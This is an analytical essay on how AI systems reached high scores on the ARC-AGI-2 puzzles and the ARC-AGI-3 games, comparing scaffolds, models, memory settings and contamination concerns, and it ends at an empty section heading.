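ARC Prize found that in 2025 an outside loop still helped models that already search in their own reasoning, and it made the "refinement loop" the theme of its review of the year. A refinement loop uses feedback to improve a program in small, repeated steps. ARC Prize also counts a model's reasoning as a refinement loop, treating the text as a kind of program in ordinary language. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, and Google's slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

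The best evidence came from a solver built by the company Poetiq. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a loop in which the model writes code for the puzzle, and the system runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix errors. The system then combines several independent runs. In ARC Prize's test, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The best commercial model without such a loop, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

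One observer objected that the solver was specific to ARC. Poetiq agreed that it was specialised, but said the larger system behind the solver was meant for general use. ARC Prize also considered the refinement harnesses of that time domain-specific.

A scaffold can add fewer points to a stronger model's score, because there is less room to improve, and still remove a larger share of its failures. *PoTRE* (2026) used 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to test a scaffold that combines the work of several agents. Compared with the best single agent, the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35% to 46% and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 89% to 94%. It removed about 17% of Flash's failures and about 45% of Pro's.

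### DeepSeek with its reasoning turned off

To see what a loop does without built-in reasoning, the reasoning has to be off. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, did this with DeepSeek V3.2, an open model whose "thinking" mode can be disabled. They tested four set-ups on the same 400 public puzzles:

| Set-up | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
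|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Write out reasoning, then answer | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Explore, then write programs | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new exploration after failures | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The first two set-ups had one attempt per puzzle and the others had two. With one attempt, the third set-up scored 54.75%, so the extra attempt explains little of the difference.

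In the third set-up, five agents study the examples separately and describe possible patterns. Five more agents read a summary of these descriptions, and each writes a Python program. The scaffold runs the programs on the examples, and a program that gets at least half of them right, but not all, can be revised once. The scaffold counts programs that give the same answer to the test grid as one candidate, and submits the best two candidates.

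Revision added only 0.75 points in Moghe and Chin's system, which could be chance, compared with 13 in Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's scaffold made thousands of repairs per puzzle, while Moghe and Chin's made at most five. DeepSeek benefited most from starting with more ideas. With one exploring agent instead of five, the system never exceeded 45.5%.

For most puzzles, either most of the five programs were right or none were. When at least one was right, choosing by score on the examples picked a right one about 95% of the time. Moghe and Chin concluded that better selection would hardly help and that the system needed different ideas. So in the fourth set-up, a stuck agent can send out two new explorers with a list of the ideas that have failed. This version solved 45 puzzles that the previous one had missed, and in 31 of them the agent that found the solution had asked for new exploration.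 Moghe and Chin didn't run the longer loop without this feature, so some of the improvement may come from the extra rounds of work.

One of the 45 puzzles shows how a search can produce a wrong rule that fits every example. The solver has to add a border of the right thickness to a set of nested coloured shapes. The correct thickness depends on the size of the innermost shape. If that shape is a square, the border is as thick as the square is wide. DeepSeek's agents preferred an arithmetic rule that sets the thickness to the gap between the shapes or the difference between their colour numbers, whichever is larger. With a special case for single cells, this rule also fits all five examples. On the test grid, the innermost shape is a four-by-four square, so the border should be four cells thick, but the arithmetic rule makes it five.

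All five programs in the third set-up used the arithmetic rule, as did four of the five in the fourth. The remaining agent asked for new exploration based on shapes and found the correct rule. The scaffold counted the four matching wrong answers as one, so it could submit the right answer as its second attempt. The mistake is natural for a model that receives colours as digits, though a person looking at coloured squares would hardly think of subtracting one colour from another.

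In July 2026, readers debated whether 15.5% was a fair baseline. One pointed out that ARC Prize's leaderboard listed DeepSeek V3.2 as a non-reasoning model that scored 57% at $0.12 per puzzle. If that was right, the loop had doubled the price without improving the score. Another reader found in the test logs that reasoning effort was set to "high", which suggests that ARC Prize had put the result in the wrong category. The low baseline is therefore plausible. It is also close to the 17% that Moghe and Chin measured for another open model, Qwen3-235B, on a subset of 99 puzzles.

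The correction also makes the achievement look less impressive. With its own reasoning, DeepSeek apparently scores about the same as the third set-up, at half the cost. The loop substituted for an ability that the model's makers had already trained into it, although the fourth set-up scored about ten points higher.

### From 24% to 91% in a year

ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the large commercial models. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private set, at $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, says it used a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles, and it continued training on each new puzzle's examples. Because its weights changed during the test, this wasn't program search by a frozen model.

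ARC Prize set a target of 85% for its 2026 *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and released the results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed the target. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

Frieder's highly ranked entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is recognisably Greenblatt's approach, but it uses agents that can test and correct their own work instead of thousands of separate samples.

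Besides the search, Frieder compressed the model to fit on four modest graphics cards, trained a smaller helper model to speed up its output, and used weights from further reinforcement learning in one of the selected submissions. The run took twelve hours. If it covered all 240 hidden puzzles, it averaged three minutes per puzzle, not far from the 2.3 minutes that people typically spend. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The increase from 24% to 91% shouldn't be credited to a single component either, because the open models also improved greatly during the year.

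The largest models no longer need an added scaffold for these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, Poetiq's loop reached 54% at $31 per puzzle.

### Had the models seen such puzzles before?

Such high scores are less impressive if the puzzles were familiar. ARC's files store each colour as a digit, and its website displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model could hardly have guessed these pairings, so it must have learned them from ARC material.

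That is strong evidence that the model recognised the type of puzzle, but not that it had seen the hidden ones. ARC Prize is concerned that if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, training on many public or artificial examples can raise the score without any answers leaking. It believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell whether it is deliberate or how much it helps.

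Comparing public and hidden scores gives only a rough idea of how much memorised answers raise scores. In ARC Prize's 2024 results, Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one, which argues against memorised answers. Berman's scored 58.5% and 53.6%, and a third entry scored 62.8% and 47.5%. Differences in difficulty between the sets may explain some of these gaps. The private set for ARC-AGI-1 is also an imperfect test, because it has only 100 puzzles, which stayed the same from 2019 on while teams tested about 10,000 submissions against them. Each score gave the teams a little information about which methods suited those puzzles.

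Familiarity with ARC can't fully explain what the loops added, because the model was the same with and without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without a loop and 54% with one. But familiarity with the usual kinds of ARC rule can make a loop much more effective by raising the chance that each attempt succeeds.

Systems without pretraining provide a cleaner test. Besides AlexNot, these include CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle in front of it. It can't have memorised anything about ARC, although its designers knew what the puzzles look like. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a single graphics card, but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. So a system can solve some of the puzzles with no stored knowledge of similar ones, but the systems with the highest scores all had far more such knowledge.

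Given a handful of examples, program search clearly finds rules that are new to the model. These tests can't establish how well it would work if the type of puzzle were also new. ARC Prize concluded that AI reasoning still depended on what the underlying model knows, and it moved on to games that give the player neither the rules nor the goal.

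## Can scaffolded models learn games whose rules nobody states?

Grid puzzles come with examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the player has to produce them by acting. The benchmark consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public, displayed on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes on the screen between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

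Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. ARC Prize's prompt for models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." When a level ends, the player learns that it has succeeded. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a ban on letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", as well as a novelty test based on program length, much like the one in Chollet's formula. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although tutorial levels can be easier. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

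ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of the ten finished, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, not that everyone did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten people who played the public game vc33. Six finished all seven levels, and one finished none.

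### Why the score counts moves

To discourage blind trial and error, ARC-AGI-3 compares the agent's number of moves with a person's:

> level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. In the paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model on a level after five times the human baseline, when finishing would earn only about 4%.

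Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

The formula squares the cap of 1.15, so an unusually efficient agent can score 132% on a level, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, but the surplus can make up for a slower level. An agent that earned the maximum on the first four levels could use 68% more moves than the human baseline on the fifth and still get 100% for the game. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the agent matched people on every level. OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average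 human tester scored 48% on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports in its revised table that the best models at launch scored under 1% on the semi-private games, with 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok-4.20. In a 2025 preview competition, a much simpler program from the team Tufa Labs had scored 12.58%, though on only three hidden games. The team trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the program tried as many of those as it could. It still searched mostly by luck, which the scoring rule penalizes.

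### Writing the game down as a program

Several of the most successful scaffolds have the model write an executable world model, a program that predicts what each action will do. Schema is one of these scaffolds, and a made-up game can illustrate its loop. The screen shows a blue square in a walled room, an orange tile, a red bar across a doorway and a yellow ring on the other side.

The model receives the screen as 4,096 colour numbers and writes code that reduces them to a few objects and variables, such as the position of the blue square, which cells are walls and whether the red bar is present. Pressing keys shows that four of them move the square one step up, down, left or right.

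**Writing the rules.** The model turns its first guess into a program:

```
def predict(state, key):
    target = next_cell(state.square, key)
    if target in state.walls or target in state.bar:
        return state
    return state.move_square_to(target)
```

This means that the square moves one step unless a wall or the bar is in the way.

The scaffold runs the program on all 15 moves recorded so far and compares each prediction with what happened. The first 14 match. On the fifteenth, the square moved onto the orange tile and the red bar vanished, but the program predicted that the bar would stay. The model adds a rule to the program that moving onto the orange tile removes the bar.

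A rule that the bar disappears on the fifteenth move, wherever the square is, would fit just as well. A solver working on a grid puzzle would have to guess between two such rules because it can't ask for another example, but an agent playing a game can produce one. If the next level has the same tile and bar, the agent can go straight to the tile. If the bar then disappears on the sixth move, the timer rule is wrong.

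**Planning.** The agent also has to guess the goal, and the yellow ring is a reasonable guess. If the room has 200 free cells and the bar is either present or absent, there are only 400 different situations, even though four keys allow about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. An ordinary search inside the program therefore finds the shortest route to the ring almost instantly, without using any moves in the real game.

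**Acting and revising.** The agent follows the plan and compares each new frame with the prediction. If the square reaches the ring and the level doesn't end, the inferred rule for winning may be wrong. The description of the game may also leave out something important, such as a row of small dots at the edge of the screen that the model had taken for decoration.

Schema's developers illustrate these two kinds of repair with an example from physics, which westurner quotes in a Hacker News comment. When an experiment failed to detect the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, Lorentz kept the aether and adjusted the rules. Einstein removed it from the description of the world and got simpler rules. A game-playing agent faces the same choice whenever a prediction fails. If it only adds exceptions to its rules, it can end up with a program that fits every past move but is useless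 for predicting what the next one will do.

According to the announcement that westurner quotes, Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that scored 13.3% on them in ARC Prize's own harness. To reach 99%, Schema reran games that had gone badly, using a stronger model. A second try would help even if the model were no better. If the final score counts only the better run, it also leaves out the moves from the failed run. The result is good evidence that the method can solve these games, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it learns them.

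### Different ways to use a world model

Four other scaffolds use the same basic idea but differ in when they build a model of the game and how they test it. ARC Prize lists their scores on the 25 public games, and the total cost of each run:

| Scaffold | What it adds | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline1 | Exact replay of the past and regular simplification | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | A second agent that tries to break the program | 78.4% | $1,040 |
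| Retrodict | No new moves until a hypothesis explains the old ones | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | A world model only when the player asks for one | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 requires its program to reproduce the recorded history exactly. A program that only lists what happened after each move would pass that test but could predict nothing new. So baseline1 also has the model simplify the program at regular intervals, replacing special cases with general rules. A short program that fits many observations is less likely to do so by accident.

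Baseline1 may not need all of this. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) acknowledges that the original agent combined several ideas, so it was unclear which of them accounted for its performance. To separate them, Rodionov built four versions. The simplest keeps its knowledge as text, the second adds an executable model, the third adds simplification, and the fourth adds exact replay.

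OPINE-World, by David Courtis, Wenhao Li and Scott Sanner, uses two agents. One plays while the other rewrites the program and looks for situations in which it fails. The system prioritizes exploring possible errors in the program's "ontology", its list of the kinds of things in the game. An agent that treats two kinds of door as one can adjust its rules for a long time without finding the mistake.

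The appendix to *OPINE-World* (2026) shows how much results vary between games. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the game ar25, but on bp35 GPT-5.5 scored 37.2% and Opus 4.8 only 2.6%. An earlier baseline1 run with GPT-5.5 scored 17.3% on bp35. The baseline1 entry with 99.0% must have scored at least 75% on that game, because a lower score would have pulled its average below 99% even with perfect scores on the other 24 games. Results with the same scaffold therefore also depend on the model and the details of the run.

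Ryan Brown's Retrodict agent saves every frame and has to show that a proposed rule accounts for the recorded history before it makes more moves in the game. This suits the scoring rule well, because new moves lower the score and the agent can check an idea against old ones instead.

In Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, a model plays each game in one long conversation. It can ask a separate builder to write an executable model of the game, and the builder tries to prove its own program wrong. *Tycho* (2026) describes each game as a deterministic Moore machine, which means that the game is always in one state, that this state determines the picture, and that a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The player sees the picture but may have to infer parts of the state, such as whether it is carrying a key.

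With Claude Opus 4.8, the best version let the player decide when to request a program, but direct reasoning without one was already strong. Lehmann and colleagues ran each version only once for this comparison, so small differences could be luck. In further tests, the GPT-6.2 models built and used programs without prompting, and needed 2–6% fewer actions than without them. Claude models used a program only when the scaffold scheduled its construction. They then needed 6–14% fewer actions, but the runs cost about three times as much.

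The executable model therefore seems more like an aid than the source of the ability, at least with strong models. A model that already understands a game can plan a short route without code. Code is more useful when the route is long or the rules interact in hard-to-follow ways. Writing it also makes the model state a specific rule that a later observation can contradict.

The table doesn't show which scaffold is best, because the systems used different models and one percentage point across 25 games is only a quarter of one game. The difference in cost is clearer. Tycho's run cost over seven times as much as baseline1's and scored one point higher.

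### From public games to hidden ones

All these scores come from public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier than the private ones. The private games also use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones. Scaffold builders can study the public games, see where the agent gets stuck and change the instructions. To show how little a high public score might prove, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions.

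The scaffolds in the table do much more than replay solutions, but their designers could still have unintentionally fitted them to the public games. Lehmann and colleagues write that the decisive next test is to freeze the scaffold and run it on games that weren't available during its development.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition comes closer to this test. Entries run offline, as in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and play hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics card and nine hours. An entry may therefore fail because its model is weak or it runs out of time, even if its method is sound.

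The first interim prize, for entries up to 30 June, went to Tufa Labs for "The Duck". ARC Prize describes it as a small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, that plays by writing and running Python. It can view the board as an image or text, or enlarge part of it. When its context window fills up, the scaffold drops the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise. Most of the improvement came from better models and from giving them pictures as well as text.

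The entries in second and third place used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, and had it choose moves directly instead of writing code, so a good result at that stage did not require code. The third-placed author also found that performance on the public games poorly predicted performance on the hidden ones.

Scores were much higher by the end of the competition. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered a $700,000 grand prize for the first eligible agent to score 100%, and nobody claimed it.

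Frieder, whose ARC-AGI-2 entry combined an open model with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, used the same combination here. The agent uses short batches of actions to test ideas about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, so a new session can continue from them when the context window fills up. Frieder's best submission scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which uses hidden games despite its name. A different leaderboard decided the winner, so the higher score doesn't mean that Frieder's system was better.

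Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, and the system had no separately learned method for exploring. It kept whatever it discovered about a game in its context or its files. One of the selected submissions switched to different weights after six hours, but those had been trained beforehand by reinforcement learning on recordings of earlier runs. They added general skill at playing such games but no knowledge of the hidden games.

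These results are strong evidence that a frozen model in a loop can learn unfamiliar games. The model was open and compressed enough to run on one graphics card, and its designers couldn't look at the games in advance. The remaining gap to 100% is harder to explain. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* says the main obstacle is perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that perception is not the main obstacle for frontier models, because they could solve games in the existing format when given the right hand-made strategy. Both could be right, since a small model may misread a grid that a large one reads correctly. Tufa Labs' improvement from adding pictures supports this explanation.

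Frontier models have since closed the gap on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in the provider adapter harness and 62.7% in the standard, notes-only one. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter.

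GPT-6 Astra did much of what Schema's scaffold asks for without instructions to do so. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, the player's position and what the player is carrying. Other notes listed planned changes to a mechanism in order. These are the objects, variables and plans of an executable world model, written as notes instead of code. (When ARC Prize also gave the model a place to run code, it built its own tools for each game.)

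### What kind of adaptation is this?

A person who learns a game changes some connections in the brain. Frieder's agent stores what it learns in notes, recorded moves and programs. If someone deleted these halfway through a game, the system would be a beginner again, although the model itself would be unchanged.

Still, this is more than choosing the best of many guesses, because one surprising result in a game can rule out every set of rules that predicted something else. When a coding system tries a patch and the tests reject it, it may have ruled out only that patch. Suppose a million sets of rules fit what the agent has seen, and it can always find an action for which half of the remaining sets predict one result and half another. Each such action halves the number that remain, so about 20 are enough to find the right set. Testing them one at a time would take half a million tests on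 average.

The calculation explains how a system can learn a game in so few moves, although real agents don't have a list of a million candidates and good experiments can be hard to think of. The system uses a lot of computation to decide what to try, then learns a lot from each attempt. ARC Prize found something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern in frontier models. Once a model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

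Under Chollet's definition, this is good evidence of fluid intelligence, since the system acquires a new skill from little experience. The gain from extra thinking is also evidence under the rival definition. How much of the performance is fluid still depends on the system's prior knowledge. The games avoid words and familiar pictures, but they can't avoid every convention of game design. ls20, for example, gives the player three lives, as many arcade games do. A model has read about many games, which presumably helps it guess that one shape is the player and another is an exit. Human players bring such knowledge too, so it doesn't make the comparison with them unfair.

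More specific preparation would be a bigger problem. ARC Prize suspects that training on artificial puzzles similar to the test puzzles raised scores on the grid puzzles. The same approach could work for games, and keeping the test games hidden protects only partly against it.

### What predictable games leave untested

The method depends on the games being deterministic, which means the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If a rule predicts that a door will open and the door stays shut even once, then either the rule is wrong or the description of the situation is incomplete.

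If results vary randomly, an agent learns much less from one observation. Suppose a machine should work 90% of the time and the agent wants to know whether its success rate has dropped to 80%. One failure is consistent with either rate. The agent needs about 70 trials to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% and the chance of missing the drop to 20%. Exact replay would also fail as a test, because even the correct program could not reproduce every random result. The agent would have to judge whether the errors were larger than chance would explain, and a bad model could pass that test for a long time.

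The games also don't change between moves, so an agent can spend an hour writing and checking a program before it acts. A trader or an emergency doctor can't do this, because the situation changes while they think. A bad move in a game does no lasting harm either, whereas pressing an unknown button outside a game could damage equipment.

The designers gave each game a solution, ARC Prize checked that people could reach it, and the level ends when the agent succeeds. The agent has to discover the goal, but it can assume that one exists and that a fairly short set of rules explains everything relevant on the screen. In a business or a research project, people may disagree about what counts as success. The decisive fact may also never appear in the agent's records, so a program that reproduces everything the agent has observed can still omit it.

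ARC Prize accepts this limit. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, it writes that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

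## How much of the result is due to the scaffold, the model and the designers?

When a system needs both a good model and a good scaffold, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. *Tycho* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.79% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's standard harness and 88.49% in the Tycho scaffold. Comparing the two scores would credit the scaffold with 84 of the 88 points. But a much weaker model would probably also score very low in Tycho, and the same reasoning would then credit the model with nearly all the points.

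Experiments can still show how much the score moves when one part changes. Researchers can run the same model in different scaffolds, run different models in the same scaffold, or give a finished system games that its designers have never seen.

### One model in several scaffolds

In July 2026, ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its earlier moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 frames.

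OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its own products, one that kept the reasoning from earlier moves and one that summarised old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It needed less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

The provider adapter that ARC Prize used in September makes the same two changes, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on the semi-private games from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

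| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. The adapter added more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off. In that case there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement must have come from better handling of the history.

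Oddly, Astra also did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next move. At the low setting, some of that thinking would be hidden and therefore not carried over.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, isolated the effect of a different kind of memory. The team started with an ordinary coding agent that could write files and run programs. They then had the scaffold add every plan, move and resulting screen to a log that the agent could search. With at most 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games without the log and 41.2% with it. Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 improved by similar amounts.

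The log was useful only with good tools for searching it. When GPT-5.5 could only read the log, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the full coding agent without a log. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Tools for writing and editing files added only the last 2.9 points.

The benefit also depended on the game. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log but averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the current screen shows most of what matters, both versions did well.

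For GPT-5.6 Sol, there are scores from four set-ups on the same public games:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Earlier reasoning kept, history compacted | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's coding agent with a tested world model | 99.0% |
| Tycho | 100.0% |

Most of the increase from 38% to 99% probably didn't come from the executable world model. At maximum effort, the text-only version of Rodionov's agent also completed every level, with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. It still had files, a command line and Python, so it could write small programs when they seemed useful.

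Tycho's results with Opus 4.8 suggest the same thing. The version without a world model scored about 79%, so the world model accounts for at most about nine points of the 84-point gap. The rest comes from differences between ARC Prize's harness and the parts that all versions of Tycho share, such as a structured record of the game and a summary after each level.

### An added ability or a removed handicap?

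OpenAI attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the harness rather than the model. The two settings contain no information about the games, and nobody would test a person by erasing their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories, although they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Preserving the model's memory therefore makes the comparison with people fairer, but letting it write a search program gives it a tool the people lacked.

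Forgetting doesn't explain every failure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is based on a review of 160 replays. Opus 4.7 played in the standard harness, and GPT-5.5 in a different set-up designed to draw out its reasoning. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one key rotates a container, and by step 6 it had seen another key pour or dip paint, but it never combined the two facts to copy the target picture. Better memory might have helped there. But in ka59, the same model completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that belief on the second level and never recovered, and better memory would have preserved the mistake.

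Some apparent failures of understanding also depended on the scaffold. In ARC Prize's analysis, GPT-5.5 mistook the game cd82 for one about sand or flooding areas with colour. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the same model did well at cd82 when it ran as a coding agent, even without the log.

The handicap reading fits GPT-6 Astra well, because general settings with no advice about the games raised its score to almost 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol needed more than those settings, and code tools seem to have given it abilities that memory alone did not.

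But adapting also requires memory. A player who forgets the result of every experiment can't learn a game, however clever each move is. Frozen weights can't store those results, so the scaffold has to. The model could already draw useful conclusions, but the system became adaptable only once the scaffold saved them.

### Different models in the same scaffold

Rodionov's study is the best controlled comparison of models and scaffolds. It ran four versions of a coding agent with two models at two levels of effort, playing each of the 25 public games once per combination:

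| What the agent must maintain | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description in text | 34.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| An executable world model as well | 33.5% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 69.7% |
| The same, with regular simplification | 30.6% | 53.1% | 58.4% | 73.1% |
| The same, with exact replay tests | 39.2% | 53.7% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

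Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 at the same effort added 18 to 32 points. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for a given model and effort was only 5 to 14 points. Requiring an executable model lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels. But all four versions ran in OpenAI's Codex with the same basic tools, so the table compares additions to a good scaffold and doesn't show what would happen without one.

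Changing the model also made a large difference in ARC Prize's standard harness. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 0.2%, 1.5% and 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a small change to the test, a new standard prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. The biggest jumps came after that change, so the prompt can't explain them.

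In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that official results can come from either the standard harness or the provider adapter, but the list doesn't show which one produced each score. The scores therefore don't prove that the models could do without the adapter. Small models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it solved 82% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

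*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because they came from different harnesses. But the claim in its title is hard to accept, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games, when OpenAI gave it retained reasoning and compaction. Astra, the newer model, scored more than twice as high with similar support.

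Tools alone don't make a weak system adaptable. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, to play the games with memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% on the public set, at a cost of $2,912. The leaderboard entry doesn't name the model, so the low score could be due to the model, the scaffold or a poor match between them. The Duke team's Read-Grep-Bash Agent, which searches game logs and runs Python, had already reached 50.2% in March, so at least one combination of model and scaffold could do far more with similar tools.

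Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later version of the PRO-LONG design, with the same kind of log, text search and command line. Using Claude Opus 5, this version completed every level of the public games. Fox and colleagues had scored 42.4% with Opus 4.6, but an unknown part of the difference is due to their limit of 500 moves per game.

Companies often choose a flattering baseline when they announce results. NVIDIA says that its agent system AVO "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 100% comes from the public games and the 30% from the harder semi-private ones, with a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. Strands makes the same comparison without the warning.

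Comparing AVO with other scaffolds that used Opus 5 on the public games is more informative. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves, Tycho in 6,641 and VISTA in 7,542. Tycho can use an executable world model, while AVO and VISTA let Opus 5 interact with the game directly. A model as strong as Opus 5 evidently doesn't depend on one particular method, though all three scaffolds help it in some way.

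With still newer models, the choice of method hardly affects the score. *Tycho* repeated its comparison of methods on four of them, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.68% on the public games. The cost of a perfect run also fell, from $2,986 with Opus 5 to about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol less than four months later.

### Games the designers had not seen

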